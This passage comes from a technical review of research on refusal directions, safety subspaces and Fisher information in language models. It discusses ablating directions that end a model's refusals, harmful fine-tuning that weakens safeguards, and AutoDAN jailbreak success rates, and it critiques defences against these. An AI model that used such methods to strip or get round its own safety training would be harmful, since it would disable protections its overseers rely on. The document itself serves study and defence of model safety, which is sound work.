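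A single reference component worked best, and using more lowered the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.063. In a separate test with two reference components, Llorente-Saguer varied how many principal dimensions of the activations the detector kept. Ten, about 1% of the total, worked best for this variant of the detector, and performance declined as more were added. The study never intervened on the model or looked at its replies, so it shows what can be decoded from the activations but doesn't measure how many dimensions the model uses or whether they control its behavior.

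The result is doubtful even as evidence of decoding. The angles of the harmless prompts were five to nine times more spread out than those of the harmful ones, and Llorente-Saguer suspected that the harmful prompts shared a template. The follow-up, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), found that every prompt in the harmful dataset ended with a full stop, while almost none of the ordinary instructions did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. The original detector read the last token, so it may have been detecting full stops.

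The follow-up removed the punctuation and tested 12 models from four families. It also replaced the last-token activation with each coordinate's maximum over the whole prompt, so the two studies differ in more than punctuation. The first component of harmless activations now had an average AUROC of 0.665, while single random directions scored between 0.54 and 0.74. A direction fitted to 100 labelled prompts per class averaged 0.982. Harmful intent was therefore easy to detect from the activations, but not along the first component. The difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts was nearly perpendicular to that component, at 82 degrees on average.

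### Paired differences and probe directions

One way to suppress irrelevant variation is to subtract the activation of a harmless prompt from that of a matching harmful one, then find the principal components of the differences. This helps only if the prompts are well matched. Otherwise, subtraction increases the irrelevant variation, because each difference contains the variation of two unrelated prompts.

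Centring the paired differences removes the direction that the previous method finds, because their average is the difference of means. For example, if two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), they agree on the first coordinate. Centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the leading component is (0, 1), the direction on which the pairs disagree. An uncentred SVD gives (1, 0).

Wang and colleagues compared centred PCA, uncentred SVD and clustering on 200 harmful–harmless pairs. Clustering groups similar differences and uses each group's centre as a direction. With a single group, this is the difference of means. In Qwen2.5-3B, several distinct directions controlled refusal about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, only SVD and clustering controlled it effectively. A likely reason PCA did not is that centring removes the mean.

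Another option is to train many probes and decompose the directions they find. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hatred. They trained the probes on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, using ten harmful prompts per kind, and stacked the 55 directions into a matrix. At every layer except the second-to-last, one singular vector accounted for at least 95% of the matrix's energy, the sum of its squared singular values. They conclude that harmfulness occupies a subspace of very low rank.

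The design of the probes could also explain this. All 55 used the same ten harmless prompts for comparison, so any difference between those ten prompts and the harm dataset as a whole appears in every direction. Suppose the 55 kinds of harm were completely distinct, with orthogonal directions of length 1, and the shared comparison added the same vector of length 5, orthogonal to all of them, to each direction. The leading singular vector would then account for 96% of the energy. Subtracting the average of the 55 directions before decomposing them would show how much the kinds of harm differ.

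The probes averaged 90% accuracy on familiar data but only 65% on data from other sources. Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only to 87%, so the information was not confined to the first set of directions.

The ablation results fit with this. Llama gave safe replies to 89 of 100 harmful requests normally, and to 91 after ablation of either the leading direction or all 55. The two extra safe replies could easily be chance, but the number had plenty of room to fall and didn't, so the model did not need these directions to refuse. However, the test of all 55 used the formula for a single direction. If the researchers removed the directions one after another, much of the subspace outside the leading direction would have survived, because the directions are so nearly parallel.

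Steering gave better evidence of control. Pushing Llama's activations along the leading direction almost eliminated harmful replies. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, a program that searches for prompts to get round refusals, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, steering reduced harmful replies to the standard requests, but AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. The study shows decoding in both models and control by steering, most clearly in Llama, but it does not show that either model depends on the subspace.

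### Shifts caused by safety training

Probes and contrasting prompts require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead compared a model before and after safety training and decomposed the change in its activations. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts, and many of the harmful ones used known techniques for getting around refusals. After training, the average harmfulness score of its replies fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

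For each layer, they fitted a linear map that predicts the activation after training from the activation $x$ before it. The predicted shift is then

$$(Wx + b) - x = (W-I)x + b$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. An SVD of $W-I$ gives the directions in the original activations that affect the shift most. These are not the singular vectors of a weight change, because a shift at one layer also includes the effects of changes in all earlier layers. The decomposition leaves out $b$, so it misses any part of the shift that is the same for every prompt.

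The number of components needed depended on the layer and the training method. With supervised training, one component was enough in the first ten layers, the number peaked around layer 20, and it fell back to one at the final layer. With preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, the number kept rising through the final layer. In later layers, the leading component predicted refusal about as well as a direction fitted to refused and answered prompts. No component taken from raw activations predicted refusal. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the choice of what to decompose matters.

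Pan and colleagues also removed components to test whether they control refusal. Removing the leading component at layer 25 ended the trained model's refusals. Removing the sixth component at layer 14 ended its refusals of attacks that set a request in an imaginary scenario, but left its refusals of other attacks intact. Perplexity on ordinary text, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 6.59 to 7.04 after the first removal and to 7.32 after the second. It was 7.10 before the safety training. The difference between the two results is useful evidence because it shows that removing a component doesn't always end all refusals. Removing random directions at the same layers would be a stronger comparison.

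These components describe what the extra training added. Llama could already refuse plainly harmful requests, and a feature that needed no change does not appear in the shift. Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that every component of the shift must help with the training objective, arguing that a fully trained model would not keep a useless one. The proof fails because removing a useless component would not change the model's performance, so a model can perform as well as possible and still contain one. Experiments like the two removals are needed to tell whether a component matters.

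### How many components to keep

The most common rule is to keep enough components to reach a chosen share $\tau$ of the total, such as 95%. With the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ in descending order, the resulting number, called the effective rank, is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2)$$

Pan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both use effective rank. It measures how compactly a few directions summarise the vectors, which can differ from how many directions affect behaviour. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, a 95% threshold keeps only the component unrelated to refusal. The result can also depend heavily on the threshold. For Shah and colleagues' second set of probes, no layer had an effective rank of one at 95%, but every layer did at 84%.

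Small samples make the leading components look more important than they are. If all 2,304 coordinates vary independently with a variance of 1, the true variance is the same in every direction, but the leading component of 200 such activations will still have a sample variance of about 19. A simple check is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the prompts, repeat the analysis, and keep only components whose variance exceeds that of the corresponding component in the shuffled data.

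Researchers who want a detector can choose the number of dimensions that works best on held-out prompts, as in the test that favoured ten. For control, Wang and colleagues propose choosing the number by its effect on behaviour. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions beyond which enlarging the subspace no longer improves control, whether the subspace is added or ablated. Their score counts a reply as a success only if it changes in the intended way and remains coherent.

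They tested ablating one, two, three and five directions. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals of harmless requests under an instruction to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions began to make the replies incoherent, which lowered the score. A score that falls as the subspace grows may therefore mean that the ablation is damaging the model, even if the added directions are relevant. Several different directions worked in Qwen, so a dimensionality of one does not mean that the direction is unique.

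### Controls of equal size

The natural control for ablating a subspace is to ablate a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, because removing four directions disturbs a model more than removing one. The two ablations can still disturb the model by different amounts. Removing four random directions from a 2,304-dimensional space removes on average about 0.17% of the variance, while removing the four leading components may remove most of it.

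*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, uses two controls for ablating the top four principal components. One control removes four random orthogonal directions, and the other removes components five to eight, which also have high variance. If removing the top four changes refusal and removing the next four does not, the loss of variance alone is a less likely explanation, though still possible because the top four hold more variance.

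The same study calculates safety only on coherent replies and reports what fraction of replies were coherent. Removing a high-variance subspace can reduce a model's output to a jumble of words, which an automatic judge may label unsafe even though the model has not complied with any request.

Ablating random directions can change a model's behaviour. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), it raised compliance with harmful requests from 22% to 45% in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, although ablating up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in the models with 8 and 14 billion. A candidate subspace that produced the same rise in the smallest model would have done no better than random directions. One random draw is too few to show how much such effects vary. With 99 draws, a candidate that is no different from a random subspace has only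 a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest effect.

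## Directions taken from weight changes

Pan and colleagues decomposed the change that safety training caused in a model's activations. Other researchers decompose the change in the weights themselves, which requires no prompts. They need only two versions of a model: the base model, trained to predict text, and the aligned model, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives the alignment update. Its leading directions are often called the safety subspace, but whether they are specific to safety needs testing, because the same training also teaches the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

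### From a weight difference to a subspace

For each weight matrix, the singular value decomposition writes the alignment update as a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term in the singular value decomposition of the weight change adds a multiple of the output direction $u_i$ to the layer's output. That multiple is the singular value $\sigma_i$ times the input's component along $v_i$. Suppose the base matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the aligned matrix has rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). The difference has rows (0, 3) and (1, 0). Its leading term maps inputs along (0, 1) to outputs along (1, 0), with a singular value of 3. The other singular value is 1, so the leading term holds 9/10 of the update's energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values.

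Each weight matrix has its own safety subspace, usually the span of its first $k$ output directions. For matrices that write to the residual stream, these are also directions in activation space. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this to monitor fine-tuned models. It treats the leading singular vectors as representing newly trained behaviours and measures how closely activations align with them while the model runs.

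A change with a large singular value can have little effect if the layer rarely receives inputs along $v_i$. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also warns that the decomposition can differ between sets of weights that perform the same computation. Suppose the layer in the example multiplies its first input by 10 before applying the matrix. Moving that factor into the matrix leaves every output unchanged, but the weight difference now has rows (0, 3) and (10, 0), and the leading output direction switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

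### Defences built on safety subspaces

Researchers became interested in these subspaces because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama-2 chat models responsible for safety. They scored individual weights by their importance to safe replies, and decomposed each layer's outputs on those replies to find important directions, rather than using weight differences. Removing the top safety direction cut average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to 38%, so that direction also mattered for ordinary tasks. After they excluded whatever mattered for ordinary instructions, about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the directions, remained. Removing either set greatly weakened refusal but had a milder effect on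 other abilities.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important to safety did little to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal. They froze up to 67% of the model's weights and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instructions. The model then failed to refuse 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism.

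Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, turned to weight differences. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update $\Delta W$ for each chosen matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. Safe LoRA compares this update with its projection onto the columns of the alignment update, here called $V$. In layers where the two are too dissimilar, it replaces the update with a projected version. The exact projection and the faster approximation used in the main experiments are

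$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the update's energy.

There are algebraic reasons to doubt both versions. If $V$ is square and has full rank, its columns span the entire output space, so $\hat C$ is the identity and the exact projection changes nothing. The approximation multiplies the component along each $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, so it is not a projection. This factor is at most the largest singular value of $V$. If that value is well below 1, the method shrinks the fine-tuning update in every direction.

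Some of the results look like this kind of shrinkage. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 4.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Applying Safe LoRA to every layer lowered this to 1.055, almost exactly the original model's 1.058, and general ability also returned to its original level. Discarding the update would have done the same. A more informative test mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Applying Safe LoRA to seven layers cut the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse from 45% to 9%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Deleting the updates in the same seven layers would still be a useful control.

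In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) collected each layer's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies and treated the 32 leading singular vectors of those outputs as the safety subspace. Their method keeps LoRA updates out of this subspace, whereas Safe LoRA keeps them inside the subspace it gets from the weight difference. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama-2-chat-7B gave unsafe replies to 3.5% of harmful prompts with SaLoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 23.7% with plain LoRA.

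These defences have not transferred reliably. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, fine-tuned two newer models on 20,000 examples, 5% of them unsafe, and measured how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.6% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 1.4% |

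CSULoRA also starts from the alignment update, but uses both its input and its output directions. It keeps the part of a fine-tuning update that lies in the subspaces spanned by both sets of directions. It shrinks the rest, more strongly where the rest makes up most of the update. Compared with plain LoRA, instruction-following accuracy fell by 3.8 points in Llama and rose by 1.4 points in Gemma. This is a good practical result, but the baselines do not include shrinking the whole update uniformly, which would show whether the choice of subspace matters. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the subspace a proxy that may be entangled with other learning.

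### Testing whether the subspace is specific to safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind these defences in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They used two Llama and three Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful question–answer pairs, which gave two weight updates per model. If the leading alignment directions are specific to safety, they should matter more for the harmful update than for the mathematical one.

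Let the columns of $U_k$ be the leading $k$ output directions of the alignment update. The projection $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$ splits a fine-tuning update $\Delta_T$ into two parts:

$$\text{parallel: } P_k\Delta_T, \qquad \text{orthogonal: } (I-P_k)\Delta_T$$

Adding the parallel and orthogonal parts to the aligned model separately shows what fine-tuning can do inside the subspace and what it can do outside it. One baseline replaces the subspace's directions with the same number chosen at random from the alignment update's singular vectors, and another uses the leading directions of a random matrix.

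They first measured how much of each fine-tuning update lies in the subspace, using the energy-kept ratio

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta_T) = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta_T\rVert_F^2}$$

A random subspace containing a quarter of all output directions keeps about a quarter of a weight update's energy on average. The leading alignment directions kept no more energy than random ones did, for both the mathematical and the harmful fine-tuning updates, so neither update is concentrated in the directions that alignment changed most.

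The behavioural results were different. The table shows each model's accuracy on mathematics problems after mathematical fine-tuning, and its harmfulness score (from 1 to 5, rated by another model) after harmful fine-tuning. The middle columns show the effect of keeping only the part of the fine-tuning update that lies in a quarter of the directions, taken either from a random matrix or from the leading directions of the alignment update.

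| Model | Measure | No update | Random quarter | Leading quarter | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | Maths | 13% | 17% | 21% | 36% |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Maths | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Maths | 61% | 63% | 64% | 72% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Maths | 74% | 75% | 74% | 81% |
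| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Llama-2 7B | Maths | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

In the two smallest models, the leading directions made both updates more effective. In Llama-3.2 1B, they produced 35% of the full gain in mathematics and 39% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 17% and 20% for random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any training has a large effect along these directions, and that they are not reserved for safety.

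The evidence for equal amplification is weaker in the three larger models. Their mathematics scores differ by only one point between leading and random directions, which could easily be chance, but their harmfulness differs more clearly. In Llama-2 7B, the leading quarter produced 36% of the rise in harmfulness, against 10% for the random quarter. Some of the leading directions may therefore be more relevant to safety than to mathematics, even if the subspace as a whole is not specific to either.

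The researchers also repeated the test with updates from narrower training. They trained base versions of Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-2 7B only on safe replies to sensitive questions, so that the update would contain less general instruction-following. The leading directions again increased both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness. But this is a weak test of where safety is located, because the training had not made the models very safe. Llama-2's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official aligned version scored 1.74.

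### Removing the subspace from a contaminated update

A defender is more likely to face a mostly useful dataset with some harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update along the leading alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen faster than mathematical accuracy.

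They report that mathematics performance and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the leading directions hurt mathematics more than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. The accompanying tables don't clearly support this. Their captions describe the parallel projection, and the scores rise with the number of directions, which is expected when directions are kept rather than removed. The exact size of the trade-off is therefore uncertain.

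General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the results, based on further checks on two Qwen models. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within about one point across all the projections, and the models refused only 3 to 6% of harmless requests. Projecting single layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B did not separate safety from mathematics either. The findings also held for a Llama-3.2 1B model aligned by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

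### Measuring overlap against chance

A search limited to the leading alignment directions might miss those related to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the leading subspaces of different weight updates. If safety has its own subspace, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should change it in opposite ways, while mathematical training should change it little.

For each of two updates, they kept just enough leading output directions to hold a chosen share $\eta$ of its energy. Let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be those directions, $k_1$ and $k_2$ their numbers, and $d$ the dimension of the space. The overlap is

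$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}, \qquad \text{expected by chance} = \frac{\max(k_1,k_2)}{d}$$

The numerator adds up the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. An overlap of 0 means the subspaces are orthogonal, and 1 means one contains the other.

The chance level matters because large subspaces have to overlap. In three dimensions, the plane of the first and second axes and the plane of the first and third share one axis. Their overlap is 0.5, which is below the average of 2/3 for two random planes. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance level is 0.02 for subspaces of 10 and 50 directions, but 0.65 if the larger one has 1,500.

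Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between mathematical and harmful fine-tuning, never between alignment and harmful fine-tuning. This is evidence against a large subspace shared by alignment and its reversal, but the two fine-tuning updates could also be similar, whatever the data, because they started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. That explanation works less well for the models trained only on safe replies, where the safety update overlapped most with mathematical fine-tuning even though the harmful fine-tuning shared the same starting point and settings.

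Wei and colleagues had earlier used the same formula to compare the 100 most important directions for safety with the 100 most important for ordinary instructions. The two sets overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers, so entanglement may vary within a model.

Ponkshe and colleagues then applied the measure to activations. They ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the aligned models and two fine-tuned versions. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last generated token and compared the leading subspaces of the three sets. All three overlapped more than they would by chance, and the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics. The results were similar with earlier tokens, and when harmless prompts from a dataset designed to study refusal replaced the mathematics prompts.

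### A controlling direction that overlap can miss

A direction that controls refusal could exist despite the activation result. Suppose every prompt varies along the same nine directions, with an average squared value of 10 along each. A tenth coordinate equals 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever it exceeds 1. For harmful prompts, the nine shared directions hold 90/94, or 96%, of the energy. With $\eta$ at 95%, the method keeps only those nine for both sets and gives an overlap of 1. But the discarded coordinate separates the two sets perfectly, and ablating it would stop the model from refusing.

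Raising the threshold doesn't help. At 99%, the method keeps ten directions for harmful prompts and nine for harmless ones, and the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. The overlap is still 1 because the formula divides by the smaller number of dimensions, so the one extra direction that matters doesn't lower it.

In real models too, the direction with the most energy need not be the most relevant. Llorente-Saguer's direction fitted to labelled prompts detected harmful intent far better than the direction of greatest variance did. Some linear classifiers can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so Ponkshe and colleagues must mean something else when they write that safety is "not linearly separable".

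The experiments on weights are also too coarse to exclude a small safety-specific subspace. The smallest projection kept 1% of the directions, about 40 in a matrix with 4,096 outputs, and most kept hundreds or thousands. A projection could include one direction specific to refusal among many that serve general learning, and still improve results on both mathematics and harmfulness. The results therefore count against a distinct safety subspace that dominates the alignment update, but not against individual directions that control a safety behaviour.

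In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that a few leading directions can be enough to make a model resist harmful requests. They aligned Llama-2-7B by DPO, then found that adding only the six leading terms of each matrix's update to the base model made it almost as resistant as the fully aligned model. When they strengthened those terms before fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the fine-tuned model complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with 52% without the strengthening. In a model aligned on less data, however, the same treatment raised compliance after one kind of harmful fine-tuning from 69% to 81%.

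These results don't conflict with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because six terms can be sufficient for safety and still carry other abilities. Perin and colleagues also report that the share of the total weight change lying in the leading subspace always fell after fine-tuning, which they interpret as erosion of safety. We should expect some fall even if the safety component stays intact. Suppose an alignment update has 10 units of energy, 9 of them in the subspace. If fine-tuning adds 10 units at right angles to that update, 1 of them in the subspace, the share drops from 90% to 50%. They also found that models whose share fell further tended to lose more safety, which is more informative but only a correlation.

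The amount of entanglement may also depend on how developers train for safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares safety updates with the main directions of the model's existing weights. Similarity was typically below 0.1 when the training used LoRA, and generally above 0.4 when it changed all the weights. This difference suggests that results from models trained by changing all the weights may not apply to every safety update, although an update nearly orthogonal to the existing weights could still overlap with what later training changes.

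Ponkshe and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion when they discuss activation steering. They accept that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in one version of a model, at particular layers and on particular prompts, and call this "local linear controllability". They dispute that there is a unique subspace that encodes only safety and stays in place as training continues. Ablating a direction in one checkpoint can establish local control, but showing that the direction is stable would require fine-tuning the model and repeating the ablation with the original direction, without fitting a new one.

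## Fisher information as a measure of safety-sensitive parameters

Fisher information measures how much a model's output probabilities would shift if its weights moved slightly in any given direction. Computing it requires only one version of the model and a set of prompts. Comparing the weights before and after training shows how they changed, but not how strongly the model's answers depend on each part of the change.

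### Definition

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ writes a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and gives that reply the probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The gradient $g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ lists how fast the log-probability of the reply rises as each weight increases. Multiplying $g$ by its own transpose gives a square matrix with one row and one column per weight. The Fisher information matrix is the average of these matrices over prompts and replies:

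$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,g\,g^\top\right]$$

For a direction $d$ of length 1, $d^\top F d$ is the average squared slope of the log-probability along $d$. Because the slopes are squared, positive slopes for some replies can't cancel negative slopes for others.

The replies must come from the model itself. Many researchers use the answers in a dataset instead, which gives a different matrix called the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this matrix is not an estimate of $F$, despite its name.

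### Why the leading eigenvectors are the most sensitive directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before and after a weight change $d$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\theta+d}(y)\right]$$

Expanding the second logarithm in powers of $d$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(d) = -\,d^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_\theta]\;-\;\tfrac12\, d^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\log p_\theta]\,d\;+\;\dots$$

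where $\nabla^2$ stands for the matrix of second derivatives, and the omitted terms are of third order or higher. The first term is zero. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so any rise in some of them comes with an equal fall in others:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_\theta] = \sum_y p_\theta\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta}{p_\theta} = \nabla\sum_y p_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$$

For the second term, the rules of differentiation give $\nabla^2\log p_\theta = \nabla^2 p_\theta/p_\theta - g g^\top$. The average of $\nabla^2 p_\theta/p_\theta$ is zero for the same reason as before, which leaves $-F$. Therefore

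$$\mathrm{KL}(d) \approx \tfrac12\,d^\top F d = \tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top d)^2$$

where $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $F$ and $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues, none of which is negative. Among steps of equal length, a step along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue changes the output probabilities most. If one eigenvalue is 100 times another, a step along its eigenvector has the same effect as a step ten times as long along the other. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, adds that swapping the two models in the divergence gives the same result to second order.

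### A refusal model with two weights

Consider a model with two weights $w$ that computes $z = w^\top x$ and refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A harmful prompt gives the input $x = (3, 1)$, and with the current weights the model refuses it with probability 0.9. The gradient of the log-probability is $0.1x$ for refusing and $-0.9x$ for complying. Weighting each by how often it happens gives

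$$F = 0.9\,(0.1)^2\,xx^\top + 0.1\,(0.9)^2\,xx^\top = 0.09\,xx^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.81 & 0.27\\ 0.27 & 0.09\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalue is 0.9 along (3, 1) and 0 along (1, −3). A step of length 0.1 along (3, 1) should therefore produce a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0045 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The exact divergence is close to this, at 0.0041 if the step raises the refusal probability (to 0.925) and 0.0049 if it lowers it (to 0.868). A step of any length along (1, −3) leaves $z$ unchanged, so its KL divergence is zero.

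The model complies only one time in ten, but compliance contributes nine tenths of this matrix. The factor 0.09 is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the refusal probability. It would be 0.25 if the model refused half the time and about 0.01 if it refused 99% of the time. Low curvature can therefore mean that a model is confident, so comparing raw eigenvalues between two models partly compares their confidence.

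The eigenvectors also depend on how the weights are scaled. If a programmer stores the first weight as a tenth of its value and multiplies it by 10 when the model runs, every output stays the same, but the gradient for the stored weight is ten times as large. The leading direction turns from (3, 1) to (30, 1), and its eigenvalue rises from 0.9 to about 81. Martens notes that, in general, the divergence does not depend on the choice of parameters but the Fisher matrix does. The "most sensitive" direction is therefore the most sensitive per unit of weight change, in whatever units the model uses.

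### How the Fisher, Hessian and Gauss–Newton matrices are related

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a function. At the current weights, $F$ is exactly the Hessian of the KL divergence above. When people discuss "the Hessian" of a neural network, however, they usually mean that of its training loss, which depends on the correct answers in a dataset. Let $z$ be the model's scores for the possible tokens before the softmax, let $J$ contain their derivatives with respect to the weights, and let the loss be cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct answer. For one example, the Hessian of the loss is

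$$H = J^\top H_z J \;+\; \sum_j (p_j - t_j)\,\nabla^2 z_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and $t_j$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. $H_z$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The first term, $J^\top H_z J$, is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores but treats the scores as linear in the weights.

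For a softmax with cross-entropy, $F$ and $G$ are equal. $H_z$ depends on the predicted probabilities but not on which answer is correct, so it is the same whether the answer comes from the dataset or from the model. In a language model, this holds for each token given the same preceding text. Martens proves the equality for a wider class of output distributions and notes that it requires treating the softmax as part of the loss rather than part of the network.

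The Hessian equals the other two matrices only if the remaining sum is zero. The sum is zero when the scores are linear in the weights, as in the two-weight model, or when the model predicts every answer with certainty. It is also zero on average when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data, a condition that *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes as the ideal end of training. Kunstner and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between $H$ and $G$ that shrinks as the prediction errors shrink. In other cases $H$, unlike $F$ and $G$, can have negative eigenvalues, which means that the loss curves downwards in some directions.

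Springer and colleagues assume matching probabilities, meaning that the original model's replies already follow the ideal distribution for each skill exactly, so the loss of skill equals the KL divergence and has no first-order term. They call this assumption idealised and say that their main results also hold under weaker ones. Without it, the loss can have a first-order term, which the Fisher matrix leaves out. In the two-weight model, if the ideal is to refuse every time, a step of 0.1 in the wrong direction along (3, 1) lowers the log-probability of refusing by 0.037, about eight times the KL divergence of 0.0049, and most of that loss is first-order.

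### What makes it a "safety Fisher"

$F$ relates to safety only through the prompts used to compute it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety Fisher by averaging over harmful prompts, so that it measures how far a weight change moves the model from its current behaviour on those prompts.

The KL divergence measures every change in the replies, including changes in wording. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "I cannot" 45% of the time, with "I'm sorry" 45% of the time, and complies otherwise. A weight change that shifts the two openings to 60% and 30% gives a KL divergence of 0.053 nats but leaves the refusal rate at 90%. In the two-weight model, a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 87% gave only 0.005 nats. The leading eigenvectors of a safety Fisher could therefore reflect how the model phrases a refusal more than whether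 it refuses.

Another problem is that weights important for all text also matter for harmful prompts. Suppose the two-weight model also answers a harmless yes-or-no question with input (2, 1), and says "yes" half the time. A utility Fisher calculated on this question has curvature 1.225 along (3, 1), the most safety-sensitive direction. The step that changed refusal by 0.0045 nats changes the harmless answer more, by 0.0061 nats. The only direction that affects refusal without affecting the harmless answer is (1, −2), where the safety curvature is 0.018, a fiftieth of its maximum.

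Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining, face the same problem. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) compares each weight's importance for the examples to forget with its importance for the data to keep. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) gives the rule as a ratio of diagonal entries, calculated with the empirical Fisher. The method selects weight $i$ if

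$$\frac{F_{ii}(\text{forget})}{F_{ii}(\text{retain})} \ge \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a chosen threshold. A safety version would put harmful prompts in the numerator and harmless prompts of similar length and format in the denominator. It would also need a minimum for the numerator. In the example, the ratio is infinite along (1, −2), although refusal hardly depends on that direction.

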